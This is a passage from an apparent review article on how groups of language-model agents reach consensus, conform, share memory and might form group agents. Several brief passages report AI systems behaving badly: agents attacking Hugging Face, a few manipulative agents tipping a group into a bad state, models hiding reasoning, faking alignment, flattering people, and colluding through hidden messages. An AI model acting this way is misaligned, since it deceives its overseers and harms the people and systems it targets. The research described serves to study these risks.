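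The researchers estimate the critical size at about 30 for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, β was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tried. AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus* compares these limits with Dunbar's number, the 150 to 200 people a person can socialise with effectively without rigid rules. The comparison is loose because the agents read a list of letters rather than maintain relationships.

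A group at its critical size still mostly agrees. By the magnet model, a group of 30 agents at this threshold has on average only one or two dissenters at any moment. It counts as uncoordinated because at least one agent nearly always disagrees, even though the majority opinion is still clear. The estimates of critical size also depend on the prompt. For Llama 3 70B, two of the five wordings that De Marzo and colleagues tried gave very different curves, which the formula didn't fit well. The time to consensus for 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents comes from a single run.

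De Marzo told the magazine behind ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to* that every model tested obeys the same law. The preprint reports an exception, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which tended to go slightly against small majorities. Poor counting doesn't explain this, because GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 80 per cent of the time when the researchers asked models for the more frequent letter in a list of 501 with a fairly close count. GPT-4 Turbo, which did follow majorities, was right 75 per cent of the time.

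Larger groups thus find it harder to agree in this experiment, but settle more predictably in the naming game. This is likely because an agent in the naming game sees its last five games, however large the group is, while here the list each agent sees grows with the group and the agents respond to it less strongly.

### A consensus with no majority behind it

Every run of the majority-force experiment began with an even split, so the group had no initial majority to find. An observer who sees 50 agents agree on k can conclude only that chance fluctuations favoured k and that the agents then followed one another. This is symmetry breaking again, even though each agent follows the majority.

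The fitted formula can be used to predict what would happen from an uneven start. In a group of ten with a β of 2, the chance that all ten agents agree on A before they ever agree on B is:

| Agents that start with A | Consensus on A comes first |
|---|---|
| 5 | 50% |
| 6 | 73% |
| 7 | 89% |

If agents copied one another at random, the last two figures would be 60 and 70 per cent. So the group would find the initial majority more often than random copying does, but it would still make mistakes. An observer who saw only the final ten As could not tell whether A had started in the majority, in the minority or tied. By contrast, ten agents who follow the majority without error agree only if one option led at the start.

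The experimenters designed the group to work at the level of how many agents hold each opinion. Agents have no memory and the names on the list are random, so little besides these counts can affect the next step, which makes the counts closed or very nearly so.

It is less clear that the computation belongs to a group. Each agent sees all the other choices and can find the majority by itself. The agents keep nothing between steps, and the program stores all their opinions. Fifty such agents are indistinguishable from one model that the program calls repeatedly about a list of 50 entries. The repetition does turn many unreliable choices into a nearly unanimous one, but the agents are linked only through the program's list.

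### A majority against a preference

In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) varied the starting majority, a counterfactual test that the earlier experiment lacked. They also replaced the neutral letters with 100 pairs of positions, mostly political, and tested nine models. The program no longer swapped the labels, because the aim was to see how preferences and majorities combine. The rest of the procedure was much the same.

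Groups of 50 agents running Gemma 3 27B, each starting with the position "gender self-identification" or "biological sex classification", always moved towards self-identification when they began evenly split. When 35 of the 50 started with biological sex classification, some runs ended near one extreme and some near the other. When 45 did, virtually every run ended with biological sex classification. The group therefore computes a kind of weighted vote, in which biological sex classification needs a large initial majority to win, and the result is unreliable when the initial count is near the tipping point.

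When the positions were "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", groups using the same model ended with renewable energy from every start, so the final state carried no information about the initial votes. Groups of Llama 3.1 8B agents also reached the same final state from every start with the gender positions. Changing two phrases in the prompt, or changing the model, can therefore make the outcome stop depending on the initial votes.

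To describe both cases, the researchers add a bias *h* to the formula:

*P*(*m*) = ½[1 + tanh(β(*m* + *h*))].

If *h* is 0.2, an agent is equally likely to choose either position when 60 per cent of the group hold the disfavoured one. With the same *h* and a β of 2, the formula gives a tipping point of about 71.5 per cent for a very large group. If a larger share than that starts with the disfavoured position, the group stays there, with about 94 per cent agreement, and if a smaller share does, the group returns to the favoured position.

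A strong enough bias removes the tipping point. For β greater than 1, the group can get stuck on the disfavoured side only if the size of *h* is less than

√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β),

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. With a β of 2 the limit is about 0.27, and with a β of 3 it is about 0.43, so agents that follow majorities more closely can be held further from their own preference. The researchers checked this boundary with 20 pairs of positions for each model, starting each run with 95 per cent of agents on the disfavoured side. Groups on one side of the line mostly stayed there, and groups on the other side went back. More than 60 per cent of the pairs fell in the region where a group can get stuck for Gemma 3 27B, about 60 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30 per cent for GPT-5 mini.

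De Marzo and colleagues also added stubborn agents that never change their position, and later removed them. With the gender positions, adding 35 stubborn agents to the 50 ordinary ones moved the group to the disfavoured side. The group stayed there after the stubborn agents were removed, so the list of opinions still reflected their influence even though no agent remembered them. With the energy positions, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. The researchers report that in some cases fewer than 10 per cent are enough to tip a group.

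### Networks with a problem to solve

In all these experiments, agents exchange only a letter, a word or a position. Grötschla, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *AgentsNet*, let agents write messages to one another and told them what the group should achieve. Each agent can write only to its neighbours in a network of 4, 8 or 16. After a fixed number of rounds it gives its answer. The researchers chose five classic problems from distributed computing, so only the method is left to the agents:

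- Consensus: all agents must give the same answer, 0 or 1.
- Leader election: exactly one agent must answer that it is the leader.
- Colouring: each agent must pick a group that none of its neighbours has picked, from a limited number of groups.
- Matching: agents must form pairs with neighbours until no two unpaired neighbours remain.
- Vertex cover: the agents must choose coordinators so that every link has a coordinator on at least one end and none of them is superfluous.

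A run counts as solved only if every agent's answer fits. The table gives the share of runs solved by five of the ten models:

| Model | Consensus | Leader | Colouring | Matching | Cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 89% | 62% | 75% | 73% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 96% | 58% | 55% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 85% | 69% | 32% | 36% | 16% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 99% | 86% | 5% | 12% | 22% |
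| Llama 4 Scout | 67% | 38% | 21% | 30% | 13% |

The high scores for consensus are the least informative, because copies of one model that all answered 1 by default would solve the problem every time without exchanging a message. Leader election is a better test, because copies that all answer alike must fail. But some successes could still be luck. If each of *n* agents ignored its messages and claimed to be the leader with probability 1/*n*, exactly one would do so in 42 per cent of runs with four agents and 38 per cent with sixteen. Llama 4 Scout scores no better than this, but the best models score far higher.

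In colouring, matching and vertex cover, an agent's right answer depends on what its neighbours answer, so these tasks give the best evidence that agents compute something through their messages. The networks also varied, so the higher scores are some evidence that the agents' answers would have changed to fit a different network. Cutting or scrambling the messages would show how much of each score depends on them.

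Grötschla and colleagues read transcripts to see what went wrong. Some agents agreed on a strategy too late to carry it out. Others assumed a strategy at the start and followed it without telling their neighbours. Agents also generally accepted what their neighbours told them, including mistakes about the shape of the network, though this helped when the information was right. In the colouring task, some agents pointed out conflicts between two of their neighbours.

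Scores generally fell as networks grew. In a separate test of Gemini 2.0 Flash with 20 to 100 agents, they dropped to nearly zero on all five tasks. Messages had enough rounds to cross the network, so distance alone doesn't explain the failure. The strict scoring explains part of it. If each agent independently gave a fitting answer 97 per cent of the time, 16 agents would all do so in 61 per cent of runs, but 100 agents in only 5 per cent. A score near zero can therefore mean that coordination collapsed or that a few agents out of 100 got it wrong. The test also used only one inexpensive model, which predates the stronger models released in 2025, so the result doesn't set a limit for language models in general.

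### Can well-behaved agents settle into a harmful state?

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues conclude from their experiments that aligning each model with human values does not guarantee that a group of them will stay aligned. They warn that someone could use a few manipulative agents to push a group into a bad state and then withdraw those agents. Their results support the narrower claim that an imposed majority can hold a group on the opposite side from the one it would have reached from an even start.

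A group counts as misaligned if it ends up opposite to its usual preference, even when neither position is harmful. The 100 pairs include "cats" and "dogs", and "mandatory voting" and "voluntary voting". Flint and colleagues use the word in a similar way, and state that it doesn't directly correspond to misalignment with human values. Agents in both studies only name a word or a position. An agent might still refuse to carry out a harmful act, whatever the others had chosen.

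Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, attributes the stuck groups to early interactions that created a false majority. In the experiments above, however, the researchers set the opposing majority at the start or imposed it with stubborn agents. The reversals in the naming game are better evidence that a group can move away from its members' preference on its own, because nobody imposed a majority there. But those agents were choosing words to match a partner, and their choices may have had little to do with what the words mean.

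Testing one model at a time can help predict what a population will do if the tests show the model other agents' choices. De Marzo's team predicts the tipping points of groups from the way a single agent responds to different majorities. De Marzo told Dolan that evaluating models individually tells us little about a population, which is true of tests that leave out other agents' choices. According to the 2026 preprint, an attacker could show one agent an invented list of opinions. Evaluators could do the same and would find much of this weakness without running a group.

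Dolan describes a preprint by Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia that comes closer to showing real damage, because its questions have right answers. It adapts Solomon Asch's 1950s studies of conformity. Models that always judged the length of lines correctly on their own began to give wrong answers when they read in a prompt that a group had chosen the wrong line. They conformed more when the group was described as scientists or judges than when it was described as children or chatbots. However, the group existed only in the prompt.

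None of these studies tested a model released in 2026. The naming-game paper that appeared in August 2026 used GPT-4o and other models from 2024 and 2025. The newest model in the conformity experiments was GPT-5 mini, from 2025, which the researchers set to use minimal reasoning. They expect the problem to get worse because more capable models followed majorities more closely in their tests. They may be right, but those models answered almost immediately. A model that reasons at length might notice that the majority gives no reasons, or it might find more reasons to join it.

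## What changes when agents keep records, build on them and divide the work?

In the majority-force experiments, the group's only memory was the program's list of opinions, with one letter per agent. Many newer systems give agents a store, such as a shared folder or a database, where they can write anything for others to read. The store changes what the agents can compute and lets them work together in a way that perhaps nobody planned.

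### From a fixed window to an unlimited store

A language model reads through a context window, the limited stretch of text it can take into account at once. Viriyasuthee (2026) proves in *Computability of Agentic Systems* that a model with a fixed window and no other memory is equivalent to a finite-state machine. The window holds a fixed number of tokens (words or pieces of words) from a fixed vocabulary, so it has a limited number of possible contents, which serve as the machine's states. If the model always picks its most likely next token, the present contents and any new input determine the next contents. For a window of 100,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, the number of possible contents has about 470,000 digits. But no finite-state machine, however many states it has, can check whether a list contains as many As as Bs if the list can be any length.

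Adding more agents doesn't remove the limit. The joint state of ten such models is the contents of ten windows, and there are still only finitely many combinations. A store that can grow does remove it. Viriyasuthee shows this by having an agent imitate a Turing machine, which has a tape of cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a table of rules. A chain of notes stands for the tape. The agent sees only the note it is working on and a few neighbouring ones. At each step it does the following:

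1. It reads the tape symbol on the current note.
2. It finds the machine's state on the note it has just left, which it recognises from a mark showing the direction of the last move.
3. It applies the machine's rule and writes the new symbol, the new state and the next direction on the current note.
4. It moves to the next note on the left or right.

The agent remembers nothing between steps. The notes hold both the data and the machine's place in its program.

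*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result for transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. The researchers prove that a single transformer with limited numerical precision cannot correctly evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length, even if it writes out its reasoning first. They also construct an agent from two transformers and a memory. One transformer decides whether to stop, the other works out a single step, and a simple tool writes the result into memory. If a Turing machine stops after *t* steps, the agent that imitates it needs at most *t* + 1 rounds. The same transformer can do both jobs if its prompt specifies which one to do.

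Qiao and colleagues also tried the idea on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with up to 30 operations. A model either answered in a single reply or worked in steps, repeatedly choosing an operation and calculating it while a program replaced that part of the expression with the result. With 30 operations, working in steps raised accuracy by 23 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 18 for Qwen3 8B and 35 for GLM-4.5-Air. With short expressions, it sometimes made no difference or lowered accuracy, since every extra step is another chance to fail. These are small or older models, so the results are weak evidence of how much the newest ones would gain.

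What agents can compute also depends on the kind of store they use. Viriyasuthee considers agents that break a task into subtasks, finish each before returning to the one above it, and never rewrite earlier notes. Many existing agents work like this. If each task can have only a limited number of subtasks, such an agent is equivalent to a machine whose memory is a stack, with items added and removed only at the top. The machine can check that a row of As is followed by equally many Bs by adding an item for each A and removing one for each B, but it cannot then check for the same number of Cs, because the stack is already empty.

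Letting the agent look up its earlier results restores full computational power, but only if the store can distinguish an unlimited number of records. A search based only on what is in the window can make only finitely many different queries. Looking up results also saves work. Suppose a task has 20 steps and each depends on all the earlier ones. By Viriyasuthee's formula, an agent that cannot look up old results needs at least 524,288 operations to redo them, while an agent that can has only 190 dependencies to look up.

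All of these proofs concern what a suitably built agent could do. Qiao and colleagues construct their transformers for a given Turing machine. That machine could be universal, able to run any program in its store, but somebody would still have to set the weights and write the program, much as somebody has to place the gliders in Rule 110. The theorems don't imply that trained models with a shared folder will begin to run a program that nobody wrote. One agent with an unlimited store can already run any program, so adding agents can't extend the range of computable functions, though it may produce the answer sooner or make a particular computation more likely to start.

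### Partners who don't know they are partners

Experiments can test whether agents start a joint computation without being asked. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, gave each of four agents a short arithmetic task and access to a shared store for intermediate results. The prompt presented the store as part of the agent's own workspace and didn't mention other agents.

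In one run, two of the four agents each needed a number that the other had to compute. The first had to add the digits of 861298 to get C_B, then multiply it by C_A, which its task did not include. The second had to add the digits of 659838 to get C_A, then multiply it by C_B. The other two agents had problems they could solve alone. All four checked the store, found it empty, and then saved their own results. The two partners saved 34 and 39 under the names C_B and C_A. When they checked again, each found and read the entry for the number it lacked, then submitted 34 × 39 = 1,326.

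When the partners shared a store, both gave the right answer in 49 of 50 runs, and in 47 of 50 when a second researcher rebuilt the experiment from a written description. When each agent had a private store and everything else stayed the same, this never happened. Giving each agent a private store is a better control than cutting off conversation, because the agent still sees the same prompt and has the same tools. The difference in results is strong evidence that the pair computed the product together, although one agent with both numbers could easily have computed it alone.

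The exchange also depended on a seemingly minor instruction in the prompt, which told agents to check their workspace again before submitting. Without it, the number of runs in which any agent running GPT-6 Astra read another's entry fell from 50 out of 50 to 1 out of 50 in both versions of the experiment. The agents still looked in the store at the start, but they didn't look again after their partners had written to it. Some models never saved intermediate results and some always did, but when a useful entry was visible, agents read it in 493 of 501 runs.

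The researchers specified the function and made the exchange easier by using the names C_A and C_B in the tasks, but they did not tell the agents to exchange results. Because entries weren't labelled with an author, an agent might have mistaken its partner's entry for an old note of its own. Abrahamsson and colleagues therefore distinguish using another agent's output from intending to communicate.

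Biologists call coordination through lasting traces in a shared environment *stigmergy*. They first described it in termites building nests, but the best-known example is ant trails. An ant leaves scent as it walks, and other ants tend to follow the scent and add to it. Ants on a short route return sooner, so the scent there builds up faster and attracts more ants, while neglected trails fade. The strength of each trail comes to reflect how its route compares with the others, and the colony ends up on an efficient one. Heylighen stresses in *Stigmergy* that no ant makes this comparison.

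A trail combines many small contributions into a result that no contributor held, whereas the store in the arithmetic experiment only passed a number from one agent to another. In *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, Jones and Hauert (2026) built something closer to a trail. They gave groups of three agents a shared text store that constantly decays and a way to send messages. The agents have no context outside a single turn, so the group can keep information only by maintaining it in the store. Jones and Hauert report that the agents cooperate spontaneously.

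### Two hundred agents in one world

In August 2026, Subhadeep Pal, Fiona Wang and Markus Buehler of MIT presented SwarmWorld, a much larger test of what agents can build on one another's traces. According to Soha's *200 AI được đưa vào thế giới ảo*, a Vietnamese news report, 200 agents start on equal terms, with no assigned roles, on a grid of 72 by 54 squares. The grid contains chitin, cellulose, fungi, minerals, seaweed and places to process them, and is subject to pollution, drought and storms. The agents' one long-term task is to find resources, experiment, build devices and write control programs that make the environment more resilient.

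The researchers compared four conditions:

| Condition | Talk, teach and trade | Copy one another's programs | Share a world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full culture | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No communication | No | Yes | Yes |
| No explicit culture | No | No | Yes |
| Independent search | No | No | No |

Agents without explicit culture see only physical changes, such as a shrinking resource or a new machine, and cannot tell who made what. To test independent search, the researchers put 100 agents in 100 separate worlds with equal opportunities to make decisions, then took the best result on each measure.

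A device stays where its maker leaves it and keeps sensing its surroundings and running its program. In Soha's main example, one agent built a chitin device that switched on at a humidity of 0.35. Another agent copied the program, raised the threshold to 0.50 and installed it in a new device to compare the two. Envisioning's *SwarmWorld* (2026), a research institute's summary, reports that most reuse began with an agent observing an existing device, and much less began with communication.

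The agents also came to divide the work. Some travelled widely to explore and experiment, while others stayed near the devices to build, program and maintain them. Agents switched between building, maintaining and scouting over time. In *SwarmWorld*, Downes (2026) quotes the researchers' description of the mature society as a set of lasting technological neighbourhoods, with a few local hubs and some agents that connected the neighbourhoods.

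For the final test, the researchers removed all the agents and exposed the village to droughts, pollution and storms, with nobody left to make repairs. The score measured how well the machines together kept up their services. Two Vietnamese reports, one from Soha and Kiến Thức's *200 AI cùng tiến hóa, tạo “nền văn minh” khó sụp đổ*, give an average of 0.0446 for shared worlds without explicit culture, about 25 per cent higher than the 0.0356 for independent search. The agents in those shared worlds could neither talk nor copy programs, so the advantage did not depend on either.

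Independent search remained competitive with the group when the aim was to make the single strongest device. In a passage that Downes quotes, the researchers call their result "a bounded form of swarm advantage" and say that interaction helps most when success depends on building and maintaining many technologies together. Full communication increased collaboration, but whether this improved performance depended on the outcome and the timescale, according to Envisioning.

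### A joint result or a collection of separate ones?

A village full of working machines might still be only a collection of individual solutions. One agent can design a device, program it and leave, and the device will work even if no one else ever looks at it. The agents are also gone by the final test. The machines still compute in a simple way, since they sense conditions and respond, but the score measures what the agents left behind and doesn't show how they arrived at it.

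If later agents compare devices and copy whichever humidity program works better, the population as a whole searches for a good threshold, even though each agent tries only one or two values. The genetic algorithm that found rules for the ring also combined variation and selection, but people had built in the selection. One copied program is too little evidence that agents are selecting in this way. To test for it, an experimenter could swap a good program and a bad one between two devices partway through a run. The good program should spread from its new device if the population selects for performance, but no faster than the bad one if agents just copy the nearest device.

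The mixture of devices in a village is the best candidate for a joint computation. An agent that sees several machines for drought may decide to build one for pollution. The final mixture would then depend on what many agents saw of one another's work, although none of them planned it. This would explain why shared worlds did better at maintaining services than at producing one outstanding device.

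A simpler explanation, though, is that a world with 200 builders can contain more machines than a world with one, and the score covers all of them. To check this, researchers could collect machines from many isolated worlds, put as many of them in one village as a shared world contains, and run the same test. If the assembled village did as well, sharing a world would have done little more than keep more machines in one place. If it did worse, the agents must have used the existing machines they saw to decide what to build next.

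*Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps* (2026) reports that a group of agents searching for materials in which electrons form an unusual quantum state outperformed isolated agents with the same brief, quota and tools. It attributes the advantage to breadth, recombination, and agents building on each other's findings. Breadth doesn't require interaction, since isolated agents can also try many things. Recombination requires a shared store, but a single agent could read the store and do all the combining. When agents build on each other's findings in turn, the result depends on a sequence of contributions from different members. The paper traces such chains behind the largest improvements, which is the right kind of evidence for a group computation. The evidence would be stronger if removing an early finding and rerunning the search made the later ones disappear.

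### Spontaneous or trained?

Developers now run groups far larger than the one in SwarmWorld. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had worked together for a few days and solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* explains that earlier designs imposed a strict hierarchy on agents, while newer agents create their own structures to suit the task. CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"* describes an attack by OpenAI agents on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. The attack showed that agents can also coordinate on a large scale when nobody has planned it.

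OpenAI encourages this kind of organisation, though its details may be undesigned. Noam Brown, who works on groups of agents there, has said that the company sometimes trains its models in environments with other agents, gives them tools for sending messages and encourages them to pursue objectives together. He said this behaviour was very difficult to train. Earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their work.

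The organisation is therefore undesigned only in the weakest sense, because people chose the objective and left the methods to training. Such training also makes the experiment with the shared store harder to interpret. The prompts contained no mention of other agents, but the model may have learned in earlier training to write down partial results and look for other agents' notes. The clearest test would be to run the experiment with the same model before and after training in groups, which usually only its developer can do.

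Even the newest models don't always organise themselves well. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* describes a test in which researchers gave 50 agents running GPT-6.1 Sol three hours to build a thriving civilisation in Minecraft. Zombies killed many of the agents on the first night, and the agents abandoned a lot of their ambitious plans. Four agents spent 11 minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" to put one piece of bone meal on one block of wheat. The agents divided the work, but doing so did not help them. This was a single informal test, but it shows why agents taking on roles is poor evidence that the group computes anything useful.

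It is also unclear how much the agents' organisation contributed to the mathematics. Brown credited the underlying model, and said he would give less than a tenth of the credit to the use of many agents. He had no evidence that 10,000 agents were necessary, and thought 1,000 might have done nearly as well. Similarly, in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5, the biggest gain came from going from one agent to ten. Groups of 100 were well ahead of groups of 10 or 30 after two hours, but the smaller groups caught up given more time.

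Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, has estimated how much faster a group works as agents are added. He uses λ, a number from economics that equals 1 if work divides perfectly and is lower if workers get in one another's way. In the usual model, *n* workers are *n*<sup>λ</sup> times as fast as one. Ord puts λ between 0.5 and 0.7 for groups running GPT-5.6 Sol, so ten times as many agents would work about three to five times as fast. His estimate is close to what economists find for human teams.

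Understanding AI reports on a September 2026 paper from Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley, in which teams scored higher than individual agents on some benchmarks, even when the individuals had plenty of time and resources. On one task, only a team succeeded. These results don't conflict with the theorems about external memory, which concern an ideal agent that makes no mistakes and never gives up. A real agent may keep returning to the same wrong idea, and another agent may notice. It is still unclear whether the result holds beyond a few tasks.

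### Can the members explain what the group is doing?

In *Conversable Complexity*, Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues (2026) argue that groups of language models are unusually suitable for studying collective behaviour because the agents use plain language, unlike ants or cells on a ring. In most artificial systems, the parts are either simple enough to understand completely or complex enough to do something interesting. Language models are complex and their internal workings are hard to understand, but people can read the messages they exchange and ask each agent what it did and why.

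Najarro and colleagues list six sources of evidence about such agents. Four apply to a single model: its outward behaviour, the parts of its input that cause a given output, the concepts in its internal activity, and the circuits that carry out particular operations. The other two are what the agents say and the traces they leave in shared files, tools and other products. In TerraLingua, a simulated society whose agents have limited resources and lifespans, an observing agent called the "AI Anthropologist" reconstructs the society's history from its logs and products. Experimenters can also edit these records and replay a run to see what changes, which is hard to do with a real ant trail.

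One objection is that the members may not know what the group computes. If someone had questioned the mathematicians in Dneprov's story, each would have truthfully described adding binary numbers or passing them on. A complete record of their messages would have contained only numbers, with no mention of Portuguese. Plain language makes each message easier to understand, but it can still be hard to tell what thousands of messages do together.

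In the experiment with the shared store, one of the agents with a self-contained problem had to find the eighth term of the sequence 3, 10, 17, 24, which is 52. It saved this under the name "eighth_term", but when it read the entry back, it found 77. The agent noted that the stored value was incorrect and submitted 52. Another agent had overwritten the entry by saving 77, the correct answer to its own sequence, under the same name. The first agent described its own decision accurately but misunderstood what had happened because it did not know about the other agents.

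Mistaken beliefs can also pass from one agent to another. *Flag Game* (2026) describes agents in an evaluation who wrongly concluded, from a paper they had read, that an automatic scorer would check their transcripts and disqualify unintended solutions. To study how such beliefs spread, *Flag Game* proposes a simplified society in which every agent sees only part of the world, forms a belief and passes it on to others. Researchers know the truth about this world, so they can check the agents' beliefs against it. Outside such an experiment, a hundred agents might give the same explanation because one of them made an early mistake that spread, or because copies of one model all made the same mistake.

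Agents may also misreport things they represent correctly. Najarro and colleagues acknowledge that models can hide their reasoning, tell people what they want to hear, or pretend to share the aims of their training. They find some evidence that models can report on their own internal states, but describe this ability as limited and context-dependent. Ordinary-looking messages may also carry hidden content. Abrahamsson and colleagues cite work on secret collusion which found that models from 2024 had limited ability to hide information in innocuous text, but that this ability increased as models became more capable.

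Najarro and colleagues therefore recommend checking what agents say against the other sources of evidence. Investigators can treat an agent's explanation as a hypothesis about the group's method, which may save them a long search for where to intervene. In the arithmetic experiment, the agents' notes suggest that each partner multiplies its own result by whatever it finds under the missing name. An experimenter could test this by changing the entry for C_A from 39 to 40 just before the other partner reads it. If the explanation is right, that partner should submit 1,360. If it still submits 1,326, the explanation is wrong, even if every agent gave it.

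## Would a group that computes also have goals or a mind?

The two agents that found each other's numbers in a shared store computed 34 × 39 together, but nobody would conclude that the pair wanted the product or felt anything on reaching it. People draw such conclusions more readily about a bee colony, or about a thousand agents that break into a company's computers, so it helps to distinguish computation, agency and consciousness. A group computes if its members' interactions reliably turn inputs into the right outputs. It is an agent if it has a goal and acts to reach it. It is conscious if there is something it is like to be that group, as there presumably is for a person or a rabbit but not for a pocket calculator.

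A cell on a ring is an agent only in a broad sense that doesn't require goals. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) proposes a higher standard called functional agency. A system has functional agency to the degree that it takes goal-directed actions, models their outcomes, and adapts its behaviour towards the goal when its actions start to have different outcomes. The paper argues that interactions among much simpler agents can produce a high level of functional agency.

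A group can compute without having goals or a mind. Ten agents who adopt the majority choice find the majority every time without any model of what agreement leads to, and they would keep agreeing even if agreement began to harm them. Showing that a group that computes is also an agent therefore takes a further premise, and philosophers have looked for one in how groups vote.

### Three judges and a conjunction

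Suppose a court must find a defendant liable if and only if his negligence caused an injury (P) and he owed the injured person a duty of care (Q). Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, discusses a court whose three judges vote like this:

| Judge | P | Q | P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No |
| B | No | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts P, accepts Q and rejects "P and Q". This can happen because different majorities support P and Q, and only judge C belongs to both. Pettit calls the general problem the discursive dilemma. A group can follow the majority of its members on every question or make sure its judgements are consistent, but it can't be sure of doing both.

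The court could repair the inconsistency by voting only on P and Q and inferring the verdict. It would then find the defendant liable, although two of its three judges think he isn't. It could instead keep the majority's verdict and reject P or Q.

In another of Pettit's examples, a group can reach a decision that every member opposes. Three employees who own their company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety measure. They agree to do so if the danger is serious, the measure is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee thinks a different one of these conditions fails, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But two of the three accept each condition, so a group that reasons from the majority view on each condition will decide to give up the pay rise.

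List and Pettit (2005), in *Group agency and supervenience*, conclude that a rational group's judgement on a proposition cannot generally be a function of its members' judgements on that proposition alone. In the court example, if A and B had both accepted P and rejected Q, the votes on "P and Q" would still have been two against one, but the court would have rejected Q and found the defendant not liable. So the verdict of a court that reasons from P and Q depends on more than the judges' opinions about liability. Once the procedure is fixed, their opinions on all the questions determine the verdict, and List and Pettit see nothing mysterious in this.

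Pettit argues that any group with a common purpose will come under pressure to make such repairs, because its earlier decisions limit its later ones. For example, a political party might vote in March against raising taxes and in June for more defence spending. In September a majority might favour more spending on everything else, even if every member's own views are consistent. If the party let all three votes stand, it would be ridiculed and could not act on all of them.

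Repairing an inconsistency is only a computation. A spreadsheet could count the votes on P and Q and work out the verdict for any panel of judges without having purposes. Pettit also requires the group to pursue a shared purpose, hold to its judgements over time, revise them when the evidence requires it, and act on them. He then adds the philosophical premise that a group with all these marks of an agent really is one, since he finds no good reason to dismiss them as mere appearance.

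### Is a group agent only a manner of speaking?

The philosopher Anthony Quinton thought that such language was "plainly metaphorical". He took the statement that the working class is determined to resist a law, for example, to mean just that all or most workers are. The employees are a good counterexample, since the group decides to make the sacrifice even though nobody in it is in favour.

A more defensible sceptical position is that "the group has decided" may be a convenient way of saying that the members voted as they did, agreed to follow a certain procedure, and will act on the result. This longer description leaves out no facts. Pettit replies that although the group could not exist without its members, it forms attitudes that can conflict sharply with theirs. That is true, but the sceptic's description also accounts for this conflict.

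The shorthand can also mislead. Suppose judge A wants the defendant to go free and knows that the court will infer its verdict from P and Q. If she votes against P, even though she believes it, P fails by two votes to one and the defendant goes free. An observer who treats the court as one reasoner will look for the evidence that made it doubt P, but no such evidence exists. P failed because A voted strategically. Some critics conclude that social scientists should leave group agents out of their explanations.

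That conclusion goes too far, because describing the members can also mislead. Someone who knew only that all three employees opposed the sacrifice would predict the wrong decision. A more useful question is when treating a group as an agent gives correct predictions, particularly about new circumstances.

### When a goal predicts something

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) represents a goal as a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is. It calls a group an agent if the group's joint behaviour is rational given some utility function.

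Without further restrictions, everything counts as an agent. Even a rock does, if its utility is the same for every outcome, because whatever it does is then optimal. This description fits any behavior, just as a lookup table can fit any log of a system's states, so it doesn't help predict what the rock will do. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if it would follow a different policy (rule for choosing its actions) in some circumstances.

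The main example Jørgensen and colleagues give is the actor-critic method, a common way of training AI systems. An actor chooses actions that a critic predicts will earn a high reward, while the critic tries to make its predictions accurate. Neither aims at the reward itself. Jørgensen and colleagues prove, for a simple one-step version, that the pair can be modelled faithfully as a single agent that maximises the real reward. The goal therefore belongs to the pair, although engineers designed the pair to have it.

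They also prove that if each member's policy stays the same whatever changes elsewhere, and the high-level description keeps all the detail of what the group responds to, then the group is at most a trivial agent. This applies to ten agents who always follow the majority, at least when the description includes every vote.

To measure degrees of collective agency, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Citizens vote on how much their own country should pollute, knowing that everyone suffers from the world's total. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent with its own utility function. They compared the errors with those of a baseline that predicts no change:

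| How each country decides | Error, country as agent | Error, baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| One citizen, picked at random, decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

(The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism uses payments that make it worthwhile for people to state their preferences honestly.)

The results fit the intuition that a country run by a random citizen isn't much of an agent. But a neural network translated the citizens' preferences into one adjustable number for each country, and with five countries, those numbers can be set to reproduce any five pollution levels exactly. So the low errors may show only that the other two procedures have predictable results. A harder test would limit how much the network can do, for the same reason that a decoder should not do a group's computing for it.

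### From termites to a "hive mind"

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) distinguishes emergent capabilities from emergent goals. A termite colony can build a mound although a single termite cannot, so mound-building is an emergent capability. Whether the colony also has the goal of building a mound is a separate question. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, the paper ascribes a goal only when doing so helps to predict behaviour. Ascribing the goal of building a mound might help to predict what a colony does, but not what a single termite does.

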